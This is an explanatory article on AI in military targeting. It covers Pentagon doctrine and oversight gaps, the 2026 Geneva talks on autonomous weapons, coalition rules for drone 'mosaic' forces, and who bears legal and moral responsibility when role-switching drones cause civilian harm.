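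*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without releasing it. The revision refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would replace a human in the loop with a human on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine also includes a warning that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas".

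Outsiders can't easily check how well the Pentagon applies its own rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials wouldn't discuss which weapons had gone through the senior review. Congress has since asked for more information. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* lists a provision in the defence act for fiscal year 2026 on notice of waivers under the directive and legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons.

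In October 2026 GAO published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The office that teaches those principles had filled only three of ten positions by February, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. But monitoring is especially important for a mosaic force, because its units will operate in combinations that nobody tested.

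According to the National Law Review, the Senate Armed Services Committee's proposed command for autonomous systems would have its own authority over operational tests. This could speed up testing by people who understand the equipment. But it would also let the organisation with the strongest interest in fielding the drones judge whether they are ready, so an independent tester should at least see the results.

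### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference didn't agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

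CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed such negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Russia's procedural objections also caused several meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

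According to the Ukrainian site LB.ua, Ukraine, which depends heavily on drones, supported a protocol or was at least open to one. Reports of the conference contain little about China and India. In a 2022 working paper, China favoured banning a narrow class of weapons whose defining features included that nobody could stop them once they had started. India has long opposed a binding treaty.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Campaigners called the mandate watered down. Both have a point. The experts now have a deadline and the task of developing an instrument, not just discussing one, but the states that opposed binding rules can block them again in 2028.

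Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, points out that 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. The Assembly decides by vote, so no single state could block a decision there. Governments negotiated the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions separately after talks under the convention had disappointed them. A treaty without the United States and Russia wouldn't bind them, though it might still discourage other countries from buying such weapons.

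For a mosaic force, the wording matters as much as the legal status. A draft the experts discussed in 2025 describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of one or more weapons and other technology that can select and attack a target. That description would probably cover A and C as a team, even though neither does everything alone. It would be harder to apply to 20 units that form a new team every hour.

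The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. If "unpredictable" means that nobody can say which drone will strike, the ban would make most forces whose drones change roles illegal. If it means that nobody can foresee the targets or the harm to civilians, a force with firm limits on area, target and warhead might be acceptable. Negotiators would have to choose between these definitions.

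### Coalitions with different rules

Allies may have to fight together under different laws, and they already have different rules of engagement, the orders governing when their militaries may use force. Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, a US Air Force research question, asks how a mosaic force could respect these differences without losing its speed, a problem the Air Force still treats as open.

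Suppose B belongs to an ally that forbids its drones to strike within 500 metres of homes. When the smoke arrives, this rule keeps C as the striker and lowers the score by one point, just as a limit on warheads near the flats would. If the ally also forbids B to relay information for such a strike, the three drones can't carry out the mission.

In a larger force, withholding units can rule out many more possible teams. If 20 units can each do every job, they can form a team of one searcher, one relay and one striker in 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways. If allies who own half the units keep them out of the attack, only 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways remain, a loss of almost nine-tenths.

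A coalition could apply the strictest rule to everyone, which is simple but gives every member a veto. It could also attach each country's rules to that country's drones, so that the software never assigns them a forbidden role. Governments may not want to share those rules in full, even with allies. In that case, a drone could be programmed to reject a task without reporting why, but its commander might think it was broken.

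Software can also blur treaty obligations that used to be fairly clear. Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions may fight alongside countries that use these weapons, but they may not expressly request cluster munitions when they alone control the choice of munition. If a member's officer requests a strike and the software selects an ally's launcher loaded with cluster munitions, the officer has neither named the weapon nor controlled the choice. The officer may have complied with the treaty's text, but the attack has the result that the country joined the treaty to avoid. The coalition could prevent this by letting officers exclude types of munition as well as individual drones.

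The Air Force also asks what gives an autonomous system its nationality, citing a 2025 thesis by Lars Okmark. Okmark argues that the law of the sea creates uncertainty for ships without crews because it calls for a ship to have a master and proper crew. If a drone boat has no clear nationality, the countries whose waters it enters may not know who is responsible for it. Markings and registration could help show who owns a boat but not who gave it its last order, and in a mosaic force these could be different countries.

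### Who answers for a strike

Suppose B destroys the launcher, and its 10-kilogram warhead also kills people in the flats. Four people each controlled part of what happened.

| Person | What this person controlled | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | The task order and the original plan | "I approved C's smaller warhead." |
| Software developer | How the program scores plans | "Nobody asked me to include harm to civilians." |
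| Officer whose unit owns B | B's warhead and its description in the database | "I didn't know where B would strike." |
| Operator | The final approval | "The screen didn't show the warhead." |

In a chapter on moral responsibility for harm caused by teams of people and AI, Kate Devitt, a researcher at the University of Queensland, writes that a person can be blamed only if they understood the situation, could intervene and were free to decide. People who lacked important information are not to blame unless they kept themselves from getting it. She distinguishes recklessness, which means foreseeing harm and doing nothing to prevent it, from negligence, which means not considering a probable harm.

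By this standard, the operator has the best defence, although she was the last person who could have stopped the attack. The commander has a weaker one. Setting no limit was reckless if the commander knew that roles could change and that B carried a larger warhead, and negligent if the commander never thought about it. The developer couldn't have known about these flats but could have foreseen that warheads differ and that some targets stand near homes. The officer in charge of B did nothing wrong if the database was correct.

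Moral blame doesn't necessarily lead to a criminal conviction. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for war crimes, and none of the four meant to harm the residents. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* quotes a warning that programmers and users may lack the knowledge or intent that courts require, because the machine selects and attacks targets independently. Critics of autonomous weapons call this a responsibility gap.

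Commanders can also be guilty under the doctrine of command responsibility if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. The doctrine fits this case badly because software can't commit a crime. Devitt cites Miller's argument that commanders must still take reasonable measures to prevent violations, and must therefore understand the purpose, capabilities and limits of the weapons they use. This duty would make it harder for a commander to use the software's complexity as an excuse, but an officer who received a new team ten minutes earlier would find it hard to meet.

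A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no soldier is guilty of a crime, and it may owe compensation. Criminal cases have been rare even after accidents that didn't involve role-assigning software. The Pentagon disciplined nobody for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, and a court-martial acquitted the only officer tried over the 1994 friendly-fire shootdown of two Black Hawk helicopters. Role-assigning software makes it harder to hold individuals responsible because it spreads decisions among more people, including civilians outside the chain of command.

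The developer may not be liable in civil lawsuits either. US courts largely protect a military contractor that followed reasonably precise government specifications and warned the government about dangers it knew of. This protection is fair if the Pentagon specified the scoring rule, but less fair if officials asked only for "effective" plans and the company decided what that meant.

Devitt expects society to punish operators after such incidents while the people who build and maintain the software face little accountability. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a larger system, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. She also draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that armed forces too often blame a few "bad apples" for civilian deaths that result from the forces' own rules and procedures. A scoring rule that leaves out civilians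 is such a procedure, and it would affect every mission that uses it.

### Logs and named approvers

Good records would help investigators separate these decisions. After the strike on the launcher, they would need the scores, the software version, the map, the limits in force and the exact time of the role change. They would also need to know what the operator saw, since the database could list B's warhead even if the screen didn't show it.

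Most of this takes little space. A log that stores four role scores for each of 20 drones every second, at four bytes per score, grows by about 1.2 megabytes an hour, which is smaller than many photographs. B's own log would probably not survive the explosion, so the drones could send copies to one another. Their clocks would also have to agree. If the operator approved the attack two seconds before the roles changed, but the clocks differ by five seconds, investigators can't tell whether she approved a strike by C or by B.

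A log can show that nobody included a penalty for civilian harm, but not whether the commander, the developer or the procurement office was responsible for requesting one. Armed forces have to assign that responsibility in advance. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's new software policy does part of this by keeping developers fully accountable for the security and functionality of code that AI writes for them. A similar rule could name who sets the scores, who checks the map and who accepts each new version for use in attacks.

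Armed forces could also name an officer who must approve role changes. This would have helped in the launcher mission if the officer had seen both warheads and could have insisted on C. But in the earlier example, a team of 20 drones changed roles every 135 seconds on average. An officer on an eight-hour shift would receive about 213 requests and would soon stop reading them carefully. The officer's name would appear beside every change, including the fatal one, and investigators would mostly use it to assign blame.

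If a tenth of the changes introduce a different weapon or a different camera for identifying the target, the officer would have to approve about 21 per shift, or one every 22 or 23 minutes. That would leave the officer time to compare the plans and question the operator. The software could make the other changes within limits that a named person set before the mission.

Devitt proposes adding questions about responsibility to the structured interviews that researchers use to study how people make decisions. After an exercise in which software replaced C with B, for instance, an interviewer could ask the approving officer whether she knew about the larger warhead, had time to refuse and believed that refusing would stop the attack. If she answers no to any of these, the armed force can change the screen, the deadline or her authority before anyone uses the system in war.
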